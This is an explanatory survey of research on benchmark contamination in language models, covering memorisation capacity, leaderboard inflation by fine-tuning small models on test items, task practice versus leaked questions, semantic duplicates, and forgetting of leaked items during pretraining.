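To use the 14,042 answer letters, the model must match each one to its question. Distinguishing the questions from one another takes log₂ 14,042, or about 14 bits each. A 64-bit fingerprint of each question would also distinguish them from other text. The fingerprints and letters together would take up 116 kilobytes, less than one part in 28,000 of the 3.25 gigabytes.

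Test questions contain details that can identify them. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) found that a 355M model memorised nouns and numbers noticeably sooner than verbs and adjectives. The paper suggests that nouns and numbers work as an identifier for the passage. When the researchers put a unique number in front of every training passage, a 125M model memorised the passages faster, although part of the gain came from merely adding the new numbers to its vocabulary. In the problem about Janet's ducks, the name and the four quantities would be enough to identify the question.

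A model can store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when each biography appears in only one wording, a model can memorise it word for word and still fail almost every question about it. Leaked test items largely avoid this problem because the training text already contains the question in nearly the same form as the benchmark prompt.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed, to the surprise of many, that neural networks can memorize arbitrary labels for images. The experiment used CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and replaced the labels on its 50,000 training pictures with random ones, so a network could fit them only by memorizing them. A network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. It scored 9.78% on new pictures, where guessing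 gives 10%. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it reached 85.75% on new pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

The random CIFAR10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, six times as many as the MMLU answer key, and the network that learned them was nearly 8,000 times smaller than a 13B model. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks began to fit the labels sooner when the pictures were random noise, perhaps because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of the same kind of object. Networks can easily learn arbitrary labels for distinct inputs, and exam questions are mostly distinct.

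"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any desired outputs for n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Llama 2 13B represents each token internally as 5,120 numbers. If its representations of the 14,042 MMLU test questions all differ, a network that takes them as input could in principle return every correct letter with 2 × 14,042 + 5,120 = 33,204 parameters. The theorem proves only that such a network exists, and training might need more parameters to find one.

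*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle this experiment raises. The same training method fits both true and random labels almost perfectly, but error on new data is low after training on true labels and high after training on random ones. A model that scores 100% on questions from its training data could therefore do well or badly on new questions.

### What one training step does

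When a model trains on an MMLU question whose answer is B, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The loss on the answer is −log p(B), and its derivative is p(B) − 1 for the logit of B and p(k) for the logit of any other token k. Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the logit of B up in proportion to 1 − p(B) and the logit of each other token down in proportion to that token's probability. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) also derives this pattern for fine-tuning on single facts.

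Suppose the model starts with 40% on A and 20% on each of the other three letters, and one step shifts the logits by these amounts. B rises to 43% and A falls to 26%. The model now answers B, so the item already counts as solved. A second step raises B to 62% and a third raises it to 73%. Each step shifts the logits less than the one before because less error remains.

Actual training changes parameters, not logits, and the same parameters serve every other question too. A formula by Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates, describes how a small step on the example (x, y) changes the model's predictions for some prompt x′:

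Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the step size and G is the error on the training example. K measures how strongly the same parameter changes affect both prompts, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. K is normally largest when x′ is x itself or a close rewording, so the leaked item benefits most. If K is also large between two questions with different answers, a step on one partly undoes the step on the other, and the model has to train on both again. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that K stays fairly stable during fine-tuning while G gradually changes. Once the model has learned an item, its error on that item is small, so later updates come mostly from the items it still gets wrong.

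Pretraining shortens this process, but not by increasing how much the model can store. Tan and colleagues found that pretrained models stored slightly fewer random sequences than untrained ones when training could adjust the scale of the untrained model's output. A pretrained model assigns higher probability to ordinary language, and training has to undo this before the model can store random sequences. Before training on such sequences, the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence containing 704 bits. Pretraining helps with exam questions because the model can already read the question, probably represents it differently from most others, and has seen enough multiple-choice tests to predict a letter as the answer. Training then mainly has to make the correct letter more likely than the other three.

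Larger models also need fewer passes over a text to memorize it. Tirumala and colleagues found this by training models from 125M to 13B parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text and counting the passes each needed before its top prediction was right for 90% of the tokens. All the models started untrained, so the advantage of size is in addition to that of pretraining.

The training method matters too, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model generates. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in training data and found that supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secrets' bits. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, stored none because the model almost never generated the right digits. This result may not apply to four-option multiple choice, where random guessing produces the right letter a quarter of the time.

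### GPT-2 at the top of a leaderboard

If storing the answers takes so little of a model's capacity, much smaller models should also be able to reach high scores this way. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*. They fine-tuned six models of 23 to 220 million parameters directly on test items from HELM-lite, a Stanford suite of ten public test sets that includes MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. One design used a single test set for training, and the other used nine and held out the tenth. They compared the results with the best scores on the public HELM-lite leaderboard on 1 May 2025.

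The table gives scores in per cent for OpenAI's GPT-2, a 124M-parameter model released in 2019, and for a 23M-parameter version of Meta's BART. The "trained" columns come from the runs that held out LegalBench, a set of legal questions. The "held out" columns come from the runs that left that row's test out of training.

| Test | Best listed model | GPT-2, trained | GPT-2, held out | BART 23M, trained | BART 23M, held out |
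|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.90 | 95.80 | 27.19 | 83.60 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | 95.60 | 98.86 | 0.30 | 98.40 | 0.10 |
| MATH | 92.00 | 97.10 | 0.00 | 85.40 | 0.00 |
| NarrativeQA | 80.40 | 99.91 | 13.49 | 94.54 | 0.00 |

NarrativeQA asks questions about stories and is scored by F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference. GPT-4o was the best listed model on NarrativeQA. On GSM8K, clean accuracy was near 0.3% and the score was 98.86%, giving a rescue rate of 0.99, so practically the whole score is recall. In the runs with nine tests, the smaller model, the 23M BART, needed 100 epochs, compared with 20 for GPT-2.

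Some of these scores may be unreliable. The small BART scored 0.40% on a four-option test, far below guessing, which suggests that it often failed to produce a valid letter and that its held-out scores partly reflect formatting failures. GPT-2 scored 96.72 on a translation test it had not trained on, which is hardly believable because it scored lower when it had trained on that test. Six of the other nine scores from that run match those of a 220M T5 model to the second decimal, so a copying error is likely. The GPT-2 runs that held out GSM8K and MATH also share several scores with T5. However, the collapse on unseen tests doesn't depend on those runs. None of the six models scored above 2.2% on GSM8K or reached 1% on MATH without having trained on them.

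A 13B model has about 105 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and 565 times as many as the 23M BART. It is far larger than it needs to be to store these answers, so its size alone is not evidence against a leak.

### Capacity and incentive

A model that can store the answers won't necessarily learn them in training. *The Contamination Paradox* distinguishes capacity, meaning the number of parameters, from incentive, meaning how much memorising the test items lowers the training loss in relative terms. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models of 34M to 344M parameters with different numbers of copies of MATH in the pretraining data. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as with none, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped, even though their capacity was the same.

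Learning the test answers can lower the average training loss far more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A model that guesses among four letters has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, on the answer. If MMLU's 14,042 test questions appear once among 2 trillion tokens, learning every letter lowers the average loss per token by at most 14,042 × 1.39 / 2 trillion, or about one hundred-millionth. If the training data consists only of test items, each 100 tokens long, learning the letters lowers it by 0.014, over a million times as much. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their 13B model on test items alone, so it had few other ways to lower its loss.

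*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can fail to memorize text it has room for when doing so lowers the training loss too little. Gu and colleagues mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained a 70M model on the mixture. At about 47 bits per person, the biographies would fill roughly a tenth of the model's capacity, assuming 2 bits per parameter. Yet when the biographies made up 20% of the training tokens, the model recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Recall began to climb once their share passed 30%. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, with the model's limited capacity going to whatever lowers the loss most per bit. When the biographies' share is below a certain level, storing more of the web text always lowers the loss more than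 storing the biographies.

A leaked test contains much less to memorize than 320,000 biographies. If it makes up the same share of the training data, each of its items appears more often than each biography would, which makes it more useful to store. Gu and colleagues used this effect to improve recall by randomly discarding some of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured a related loss when seven eighths of the training tokens were worthless filler. Capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. With the larger loss, a 13B model would still store 0.05 bits per parameter, or about 81 megabytes, which is some 23,000 times the size of the MMLU answer key. Real pretraining dilutes a leaked test far more than seven to one, so these figures don't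 estimate what a model would recall from a web-sized dataset.

Larger models need less exposure to material before they memorize it. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, which went up to 6.9B, the share of the training data that material had to make up before a model could recall it fell as a power of model size, because a large model has already learned the most valuable patterns in the web text and has capacity left for rarer material. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports the same trend in the Hubble models, whose training data contains deliberately planted test items. After 500 billion tokens, the 1B model showed large effects only for items with many duplicates, while the 8B model also showed strong effects at moderate numbers. The paper attributes this to the smaller model's lower capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, though, even a 1B model could hold 250 megabytes, so competition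 from the rest of the data is a likelier reason than lack of space. If the trend continues beyond 8B, a 13B model should memorize leaked items after too little exposure to change a 1B model's score much.

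## How close the training data must be to the test

Training data can help a model with a test without containing any of its questions. It may contain practice questions from other exams, new questions built on the same template, or reworded test items like those that raised Llama 2 13B to GPT-4's scores. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination by test samples from "biased overtraining" on the kind of task in the test. If such overtraining alone could add 30 points on MMLU or 65 on GSM8K, gains of that size in a 13B model could be explained without a leak.

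### From practice questions to the test itself

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues continued the training of four models, with 1.3B to 7B parameters, on data from 16 benchmarks. They used four settings, each closer to the tests than the one before. The first used only MMLU's auxiliary training set, which consists of multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The second added the training sets of the other 15 benchmarks, and the third added the test prompts, which are the task descriptions and solved examples that accompany the questions in a test. The fourth added all the test items. The table shows the scores of the largest model, Llama 2 7B, in per cent. HellaSwag tests common sense, ARC-Easy tests school science, and C3 tests reading comprehension in Chinese.

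| Training data added | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.95 | 12.96 | 55.34 | 72.52 | 37.72 |
| MMLU auxiliary set | 51.61 | 2.43 | 49.46 | 61.87 | 78.10 |
| all training sets | 52.15 | 23.88 | 61.08 | 76.60 | 78.31 |
| the same, with test prompts | 56.04 | 30.17 | 61.19 | 76.64 | 78.62 |
| the same, with test sets | 96.34 | 37.60 | 99.47 | 99.54 | 98.62 |

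Training Llama 2 7B on everything except the test items raised its MMLU score by 13 points, which brought it close to the 57.8% of a 30B model from the previous Llama generation. Adding the test items raised the score by another 40 points. After training with the test prompts, the 1.3B model phi-1.5 overtook the 65B Llama on two reading tests. But none of the four models scored above 57% on MMLU until it had trained on the test items.

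With the practised model as the baseline, the rescue rate for Llama 2 7B on MMLU is (0.963 − 0.560) / (1 − 0.560), or 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.75 for OpenLLaMA 3B, and 0.53 for phi-1.5 and 0.25 for GPT-Neo, both 1.3B models. The larger models gained more from the same leak, but the gap between the two 1.3B models shows that pretraining also matters. A 13B model would probably rescue at least as many items as the 7B model.

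The full leak helped far less on GSM8K. Llama 2 7B scored 37.6% after training on every test problem, 7 points more than with practice problems and prompts. This is close to the 40.1% that Zhu and colleagues' 7B model reached on leaked GSM8K problems. Phi-1.5 fell from 28.5% before any of this training to 22.8% with the leaked test. The smaller effect may be because a GSM8K answer takes several correct steps, while an MMLU answer is one letter, and because the GSM8K test was a small part of a mixture of 16 benchmarks.

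Training for one test also lowered scores on others. After training on the MMLU auxiliary set, Llama 2 7B fell from 13.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K and from 25.9% to zero on CoQA, a test of questions in conversation. The model had probably stopped writing out its steps after training on so many questions with one-letter answers. Its ARC-Easy score fell by more than 10 points, although the auxiliary set includes ARC questions. But its score on C3, a Chinese test, doubled. Adding C3's own training set then raised that score by only 0.2 points, so nearly the whole gain came from English multiple-choice practice, which taught the model how to answer such questions but cannot have taught it much Chinese.

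Zhou and colleagues also tested abilities that the benchmarks' training sets did not cover. Training on those sets, without any test items, lowered the share of HumanEval tasks that Llama 2 7B solved within ten attempts from 26.8% to 8.5%. Its news summaries became nearly useless, and their score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 8.67 to 0.25. Further fine-tuning on general requests repaired the summaries almost completely. After fine-tuning on programming requests instead, the model solved 20.7% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 28.7% for a version without the benchmark training.

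The design has two weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues trained the models on benchmark data alone, and they expect that a leak inside a huge pretraining collection might behave differently. They also held out no test items, so some of the 40 points on MMLU may come from further practice rather than recall. *LeakScale* (2026) addresses this problem with a causal estimate.

### Training on the test task

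Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much practice without test items contributes to the scores of released models. In late 2023, technical reports began to mention preparing models for benchmark-style tasks during pretraining. Some developers added example requests and answers to the pretraining data or rewrote part of it to resemble question answering. Others chose their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can effectively detect or forbid these practices. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

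Their study covers 56 models straight from pretraining, with 70M to 70B parameters. Seven have 13B, among them Llama 2 13B. Models that have used more computing power usually score higher, so a fair comparison has to allow for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate a model's training compute C as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Llama 2 13B that is 6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

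accuracy = g + α · max(0, log C − k) + θ · N

Here g is the accuracy of random guessing, and k is the value of log C below which accuracy stays at g. Above k, accuracy rises linearly with log C, with slope α. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

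If the newer models' lead comes from practice, it should disappear once every model has had the same practice. Before the MMLU test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models for three epochs on the auxiliary set of about 100,000 questions that Zhou and colleagues had used. Before the GSM8K test, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones little, and the remaining lead, θ, was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

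The researchers could also create such a lead on purpose. They trained copies of the older models on practice data for one epoch, and these copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. The difference vanished again when both the copies and the originals were trained further on practice data.

The newer models' lead on MMLU seems to depend on the multiple-choice format. They are better at picking a letter but don't necessarily know more. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the model sees no list of options and its answer is the text it gives the highest probability. The newer models had no significant lead in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the two tests as lettered multiple-choice questions, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. The lead on MMLU vanished when they turned it into a cloze test.

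This is evidence against recall as the main cause, and the ARC and HellaSwag results are stronger evidence than the MMLU result. A model that had memorised MMLU items in their usual form would have learned the answer letters, so it might well lose its advantage in a cloze test. But leaked ARC or HellaSwag items should help at least as much in the standard cloze format, and the newer models had no lead there.

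The fine-tuning correction is weaker evidence about leaks. Three epochs of training on 100,000 or more questions could weaken a model's memory of leaked items and so hide a leak. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues validated the correction on models that had practised the test task, not on models that had trained on test items. Their result also describes averages across 56 models, so one contaminated model would hardly change it.

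Still, the averages give a rough estimate of how much task practice could help a 13B model. Adding 7 points to Llama 2 13B's MMLU score gives about 62%, close to the 62.5% estimated earlier from the 7B model's unseen half. Adding 19 points to its GSM8K score gives about 48%. These figures are extrapolated from models of many sizes, but they are far below the 85.9% on MMLU and 95.3% on GSM8K that the 13B model reached after training on the reworded tests. Task practice on this scale would explain about a quarter of the gain on each benchmark.

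Longer pretraining is another legitimate way for a small model to reach a surprisingly high score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, closely matches Llama 2 70B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens and used a similar amount of compute.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend that benchmarks give all models equal practice by default. This takes a lot of computing time, about 10,000 hours on H100 processors to fine-tune the 56 models, and many tasks may not have enough suitable practice data.

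### New versions of the same items

MMLU's auxiliary questions come from other exams. Spiesberger and colleagues used much closer training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7B model: duplicates of the test items themselves. In three experiments, including the MuSR one described earlier, they fine-tuned the model on duplicates of half a benchmark and tested it on the original items of both halves. Some runs used exact duplicates and others semantic ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, supplied reasoning for Olmo to imitate.

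Each benchmark also had a control, another benchmark from a related field. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it reaches the unseen half but not the control. In that case, the model has learned something about the benchmark beyond the answers to particular items, but this helps little elsewhere.

For MuSR, Spiesberger and colleagues used 250 murder mysteries, each with two suspects. A program had built every story from a tree of facts, including the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, so they could have GPT-4 write a new story from the same tree, or go further and replace the facts about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, they paraphrased the text, shuffled the clues, or substituted whole categories, such as shapes for colours. For MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, they produced reworded descriptions and differently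 written solutions.

The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. ARC-Challenge was the control for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval was the control for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Similar texts" are the fine-tuning examples from Olmo 3's own data that come closest to the test items without being duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

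| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | same facts, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | innocent suspect's facts replaced | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
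| | paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | shuffled, substituted, paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model scored almost the same on an item whether it had trained on a word-for-word copy, a new story with the same facts, or no version of that item. If the model guesses between two suspects whenever it can't solve a mystery, and so is right half the time, it went from solving about a third of the mysteries to about three quarters.

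The results on MBPP were different. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, which is consistent with the model recalling answers. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain is less certain than the gain on MuSR.

Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy on both halves by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes took the puzzles and their worked solutions too far from the originals. A training text can evidently share a test item's logical structure and still be too different to help.

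### What carried over to the unseen half

The fine-tuning data contains no duplicates of any kind for items in the unseen half of MuSR, but it does contain 125 other mysteries from the same generator, with a stronger model's reasoning. The gain on that half therefore comes from practice, as in the work of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, but with practice questions far closer to the test. It measures how useful such questions are, whether or not they are called duplicates.

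The model could have learned both the answer format and the structure of the mysteries from them. Learning the answer format was enough to double Llama 2 7B's score on C3. A model that learned the structure could check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity throughout the benchmark. This would be shallow generalisation, because the method may be useless for detective stories that are constructed differently.

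Olmo 3 could also have learned Opus 4.5's way of reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the MuSR experiment with solutions from a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, and Olmo 3 then reached 81 to 83% instead of 86 to 87%. GPT-4.1 mini itself scores 84.0%, and Opus 4.5 scores 91.6%. The stronger teacher thus added about 5 points, but training on the weaker teacher's solutions still raised the score by more than 15, which could come from format, structure or a general habit of careful reasoning. Training Olmo 3 on Opus 4.5's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help separate these explanations.

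Spiesberger and colleagues answer part of this objection by fine-tuning on the similar texts. This barely changed accuracy on MuSR, and they conclude that a shared topic is not enough. But the comparison is less demanding than it sounds. The texts closest to MuSR items had a similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 means the same direction in the embedding space, and a manual check found nothing that resembled a MuSR problem. Most of the texts closest to ZebraLogic were much easier puzzles, and training the model on them lowered its score by 14 points. The paper also describes Opus's reasoning as part of the data for the duplicates, not for the similar texts. If the similar texts kept their original answers, the two conditions differed in the teacher as well as in the questions.

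MBPP is the closest comparison, because Olmo 3's data contains many tasks of that type. Training on semantic duplicates gave 53.6% on the unseen half of the benchmark, and training on similar texts gave 48.8%. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The control benchmarks are also a problem. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, barely above the score of about 24% expected from guessing. ARC-Challenge tests science, so a model could become much better at logic puzzles without improving on it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a flat score on such controls is only weak evidence, and they advise choosing controls on which the model scores well above chance.

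HumanEval meets that condition, and it is the only control on which the score rose. Olmo 3 improved on it from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, but fell to 49.2% after training on exact duplicates. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, suggested that the reworded tasks were varied enough to demand some generalisation. That is plausible, since a model can learn what several different solutions to one task have in common. If so, the contaminated data also made the model better at programming. Of the three benchmarks, only MuSR clearly shows a gain that does not extend beyond the benchmark, and its control was too hard for the result to be conclusive.

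Spiesberger and colleagues discovered that Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test during its reinforcement learning stage, so many items in the "unseen" half were not new to the model. Its 6.5-point gain on that half after training on exact duplicates might be generalisation, or the extra training might have made it easier for the model to use answers it had already learned. The 5-point gap between the halves is also hard to interpret, because the earlier training included items from both. The developers of Olmo 3 have since corrected the error. MBPP has a milder form of the same problem, since Olmo 3's data contains semantic duplicates of every MBPP test item.

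Another possible objection is that the experiments on the three benchmarks used LoRA adapters, and an adapter with few parameters might push a model towards simple templates instead of general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that any such limit applies equally to exact duplicates, semantic duplicates and similar texts, so it cannot explain the differences between them. This answers the objection to the comparisons, but not to the claim that the gains are shallow, because if adapters limit transfer to other benchmarks, all the controls would stay flat in every condition.

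If developers can bring every common task into the training data, a model may be useful even if it generalises poorly beyond those tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but ask developers to say openly that they have given up the separation between training and test data. They also doubt that filling in between known tasks is as good in practice as handling unfamiliar ones. They regard the gains as a mixture that a benchmark score can't separate, not as illusory.

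### Four duplicates per 10,000 examples

The models in these experiments trained only on duplicates. To test a more ordinary mixture, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with 7B to 9B parameters for ten epochs on 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. In one contaminated version of this set, they replaced 500 examples (5%) with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four for each item. In another, they used four exact copies of each item instead.

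The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from MBPP, where about 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a test item were semantic duplicates. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows what might happen if MuSR had leaked as widely as MBPP. The table gives MuSR accuracy after ten epochs, in per cent.

| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
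|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

After training with semantic duplicates, the three models scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher on unseen items than after clean training, and all three differences were statistically significant. In the abstract of the earlier version, Spiesberger and colleagues gave this gain as 13 to 19 points, although the results section already contained the lower figures. They have since corrected the abstract to 10 to 11 points.

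The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain. After five epochs, the contaminated model was 0.9 points behind the clean one on unseen items. Over the next five, it gained 5.9 points while the clean model lost 6.4, so more than half of the final difference comes from the clean model's decline. The clean model began at 49.8%, no better than guessing between two suspects, and ended at 51.0%. The significance tests compare the models question by question, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing because their contaminated versions were already significantly ahead after five epochs.

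These runs also partly test the format explanation. Exact copies teach MuSR's format as well as semantic duplicates do, so if the gains came only from learning the format, both should help equally on unseen items. They did for the Qwen models, within the margin of error. For Olmo 3, exact copies added nothing and semantic duplicates added 11 points, though the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.084). The semantic duplicates are 500 different texts, while the exact set repeats 125 texts four times, and the greater variety of the duplicates may have helped Olmo 3 learn a method.

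Exact copies produced near-perfect scores on the seen half, which practice never did. Qwen3 8B answered 99.2% of those items correctly and Qwen3.5 9B answered all of them, with overfitting gaps of 34 and 25 points. With four copies over ten epochs, each model trained on every item 40 times, in a set where 95% of the examples had nothing to do with MuSR. Both models are smaller than 13B, and larger models tend to memorise sooner, so a comparable 13B model would probably do the same.

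With semantic duplicates, none of the three models got above 78% on the seen half, and the gaps were only 3 to 7 points. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rewording the test questions did little to prevent inflated scores. The results probably differ because a reworded GSM8K problem keeps its numbers, while the MuSR duplicates told new stories with some of the facts replaced, so they had much less in common with the test questions.

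## How many repetitions it takes, and how further training weakens the effect

Yang and colleagues trained their 13B model on every reworded MMLU question 16 times, with no other data in between and no training afterwards. In ordinary pretraining, other text surrounds and follows any leaked test questions. Several groups have measured the effect of a leak under those conditions by deliberately adding test questions to training data. Their models have 0.1B to 8B parameters, so any figure for a 13B model is an extrapolation.

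### From 4 to 144 copies

In *How much can we forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of 124M to 1.6B parameters from scratch on educational web text mixed with test questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. They divided the questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks and kept one group of 10,000 questions out of training. Each question in the other groups appeared 4, 12, 32 or 144 times, at random places in the data. One passage of the paper gives 36 instead of 32, but the results table, the figures and the discussion of the results all give 32, so 36 is probably a mistake.

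The training text contained each question with only its correct answer. In the test, the model's choice is the answer option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Some benchmarks offer two options and others three or four, so guessing would score about 37% on the mix.

A held-out question is a fair comparison only if no question in the training data reveals its answer. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks, and some pairs spanned two benchmarks. For example, the answer to an ARC-Easy question about a toy boat is that waves transfer energy, and an MMLU question asks what a wave transfers. They removed such questions with a strict filter that discarded nearly a third of MMLU. To check the filter, they tested a clean model and a heavily contaminated one on 10,000 questions that neither had been trained on. The contaminated model scored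 above 97% on the questions from its training data but 42.2% on the new ones, compared with 41.9% for the clean model.

Almost all of the gain therefore came from recall. In Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned 7B model, about a fifth of the improvement carried over to unseen questions. The difference may come from the answer format, which a model can learn during fine-tuning but hardly needs when it only rates possible continuations.

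In the main comparison, each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla multiple of a training run is its number of tokens per parameter divided by 20, so one multiple is 2.5 billion tokens for the 124M model and 32 billion for the 1.6B model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three smaller models after one multiple.

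| Copies of each question | 124M | 350M | 774M |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (held out) | 42.22 | 44.72 | 49.16 |
| 4 | 48.14 | 55.69 | 64.76 |
| 12 | 56.92 | 69.90 | 81.30 |
| 32 | 80.70 | 89.20 | 92.95 |
| 144 | 96.45 | 95.50 | 96.05 |

The 1.6B model scored 52.06% on held-out questions, 67.61% on those it had seen 4 times and 95.40% on those it had seen 144 times. With 4 copies, it correctly answered about a third of the questions it would otherwise have missed, compared with a tenth for the 124M model. With 144 copies, models of every size correctly answered more than 90% of the questions they would otherwise have missed, so model size matters most when there are few copies.

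The effect of a single copy was too small to measure reliably. In preliminary runs, one copy often changed accuracy by one or two points, about the margin of error. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the 15.6-point gap at four copies that one copy could raise the 774M model's accuracy by as much as 3 points. One copy of 10,000 questions is about half a million tokens, or 0.003% of that model's training data.

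These results hold for one Chinchilla multiple. When all the models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies produced a gap of 5 points at 124M and 20 points at 1.6B. For the 1.6B model, 7 billion tokens is only a fifth of a multiple, and with the full 32 billion the gap shrank to 15.6 points. For questions repeated 12 times, the 124M model's gap rose from 14.7 points after one multiple to 18 after two, but was no longer detectable after 15 multiples.

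### Forgetting during pretraining

Spreading a fixed number of copies over a longer run puts them further apart and leaves more new text after most of them. To isolate the effect of later text, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies between the first and second Chinchilla multiple of a 124M-parameter model's training run, then continued on clean data. Immediately after the contaminated stretch, the loss on seen questions was far below the loss on held-out ones. One multiple later, much of that difference had disappeared, but accuracy was still higher on the seen questions at every repetition level. After five multiples of clean data, accuracy no longer differed detectably, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

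The difference reaches zero only if the later text is new. When Bordt and colleagues instead repeated the same 100 million tokens after the contaminated stretch, forgetting stopped before that point. They suggest that forgetting leveled off in some earlier studies, including the one by Tirumala and colleagues, because those studies trained models on one dataset repeatedly.

In their experiment with the largest models, Bordt and colleagues used OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two released models with public training data. They took a partly pretrained version of each, trained it on four copies of HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, WinoGrande (which asks which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence) and PIQA (which tests common sense about physical objects), and then resumed the original pretraining. The leak raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17 points on average. After another 25,000 training steps, or 13% of the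 remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. WinoGrande and ARC-Easy scores no longer differed significantly from those before the leak, while HellaSwag and PIQA scores were still about 2 points too high.

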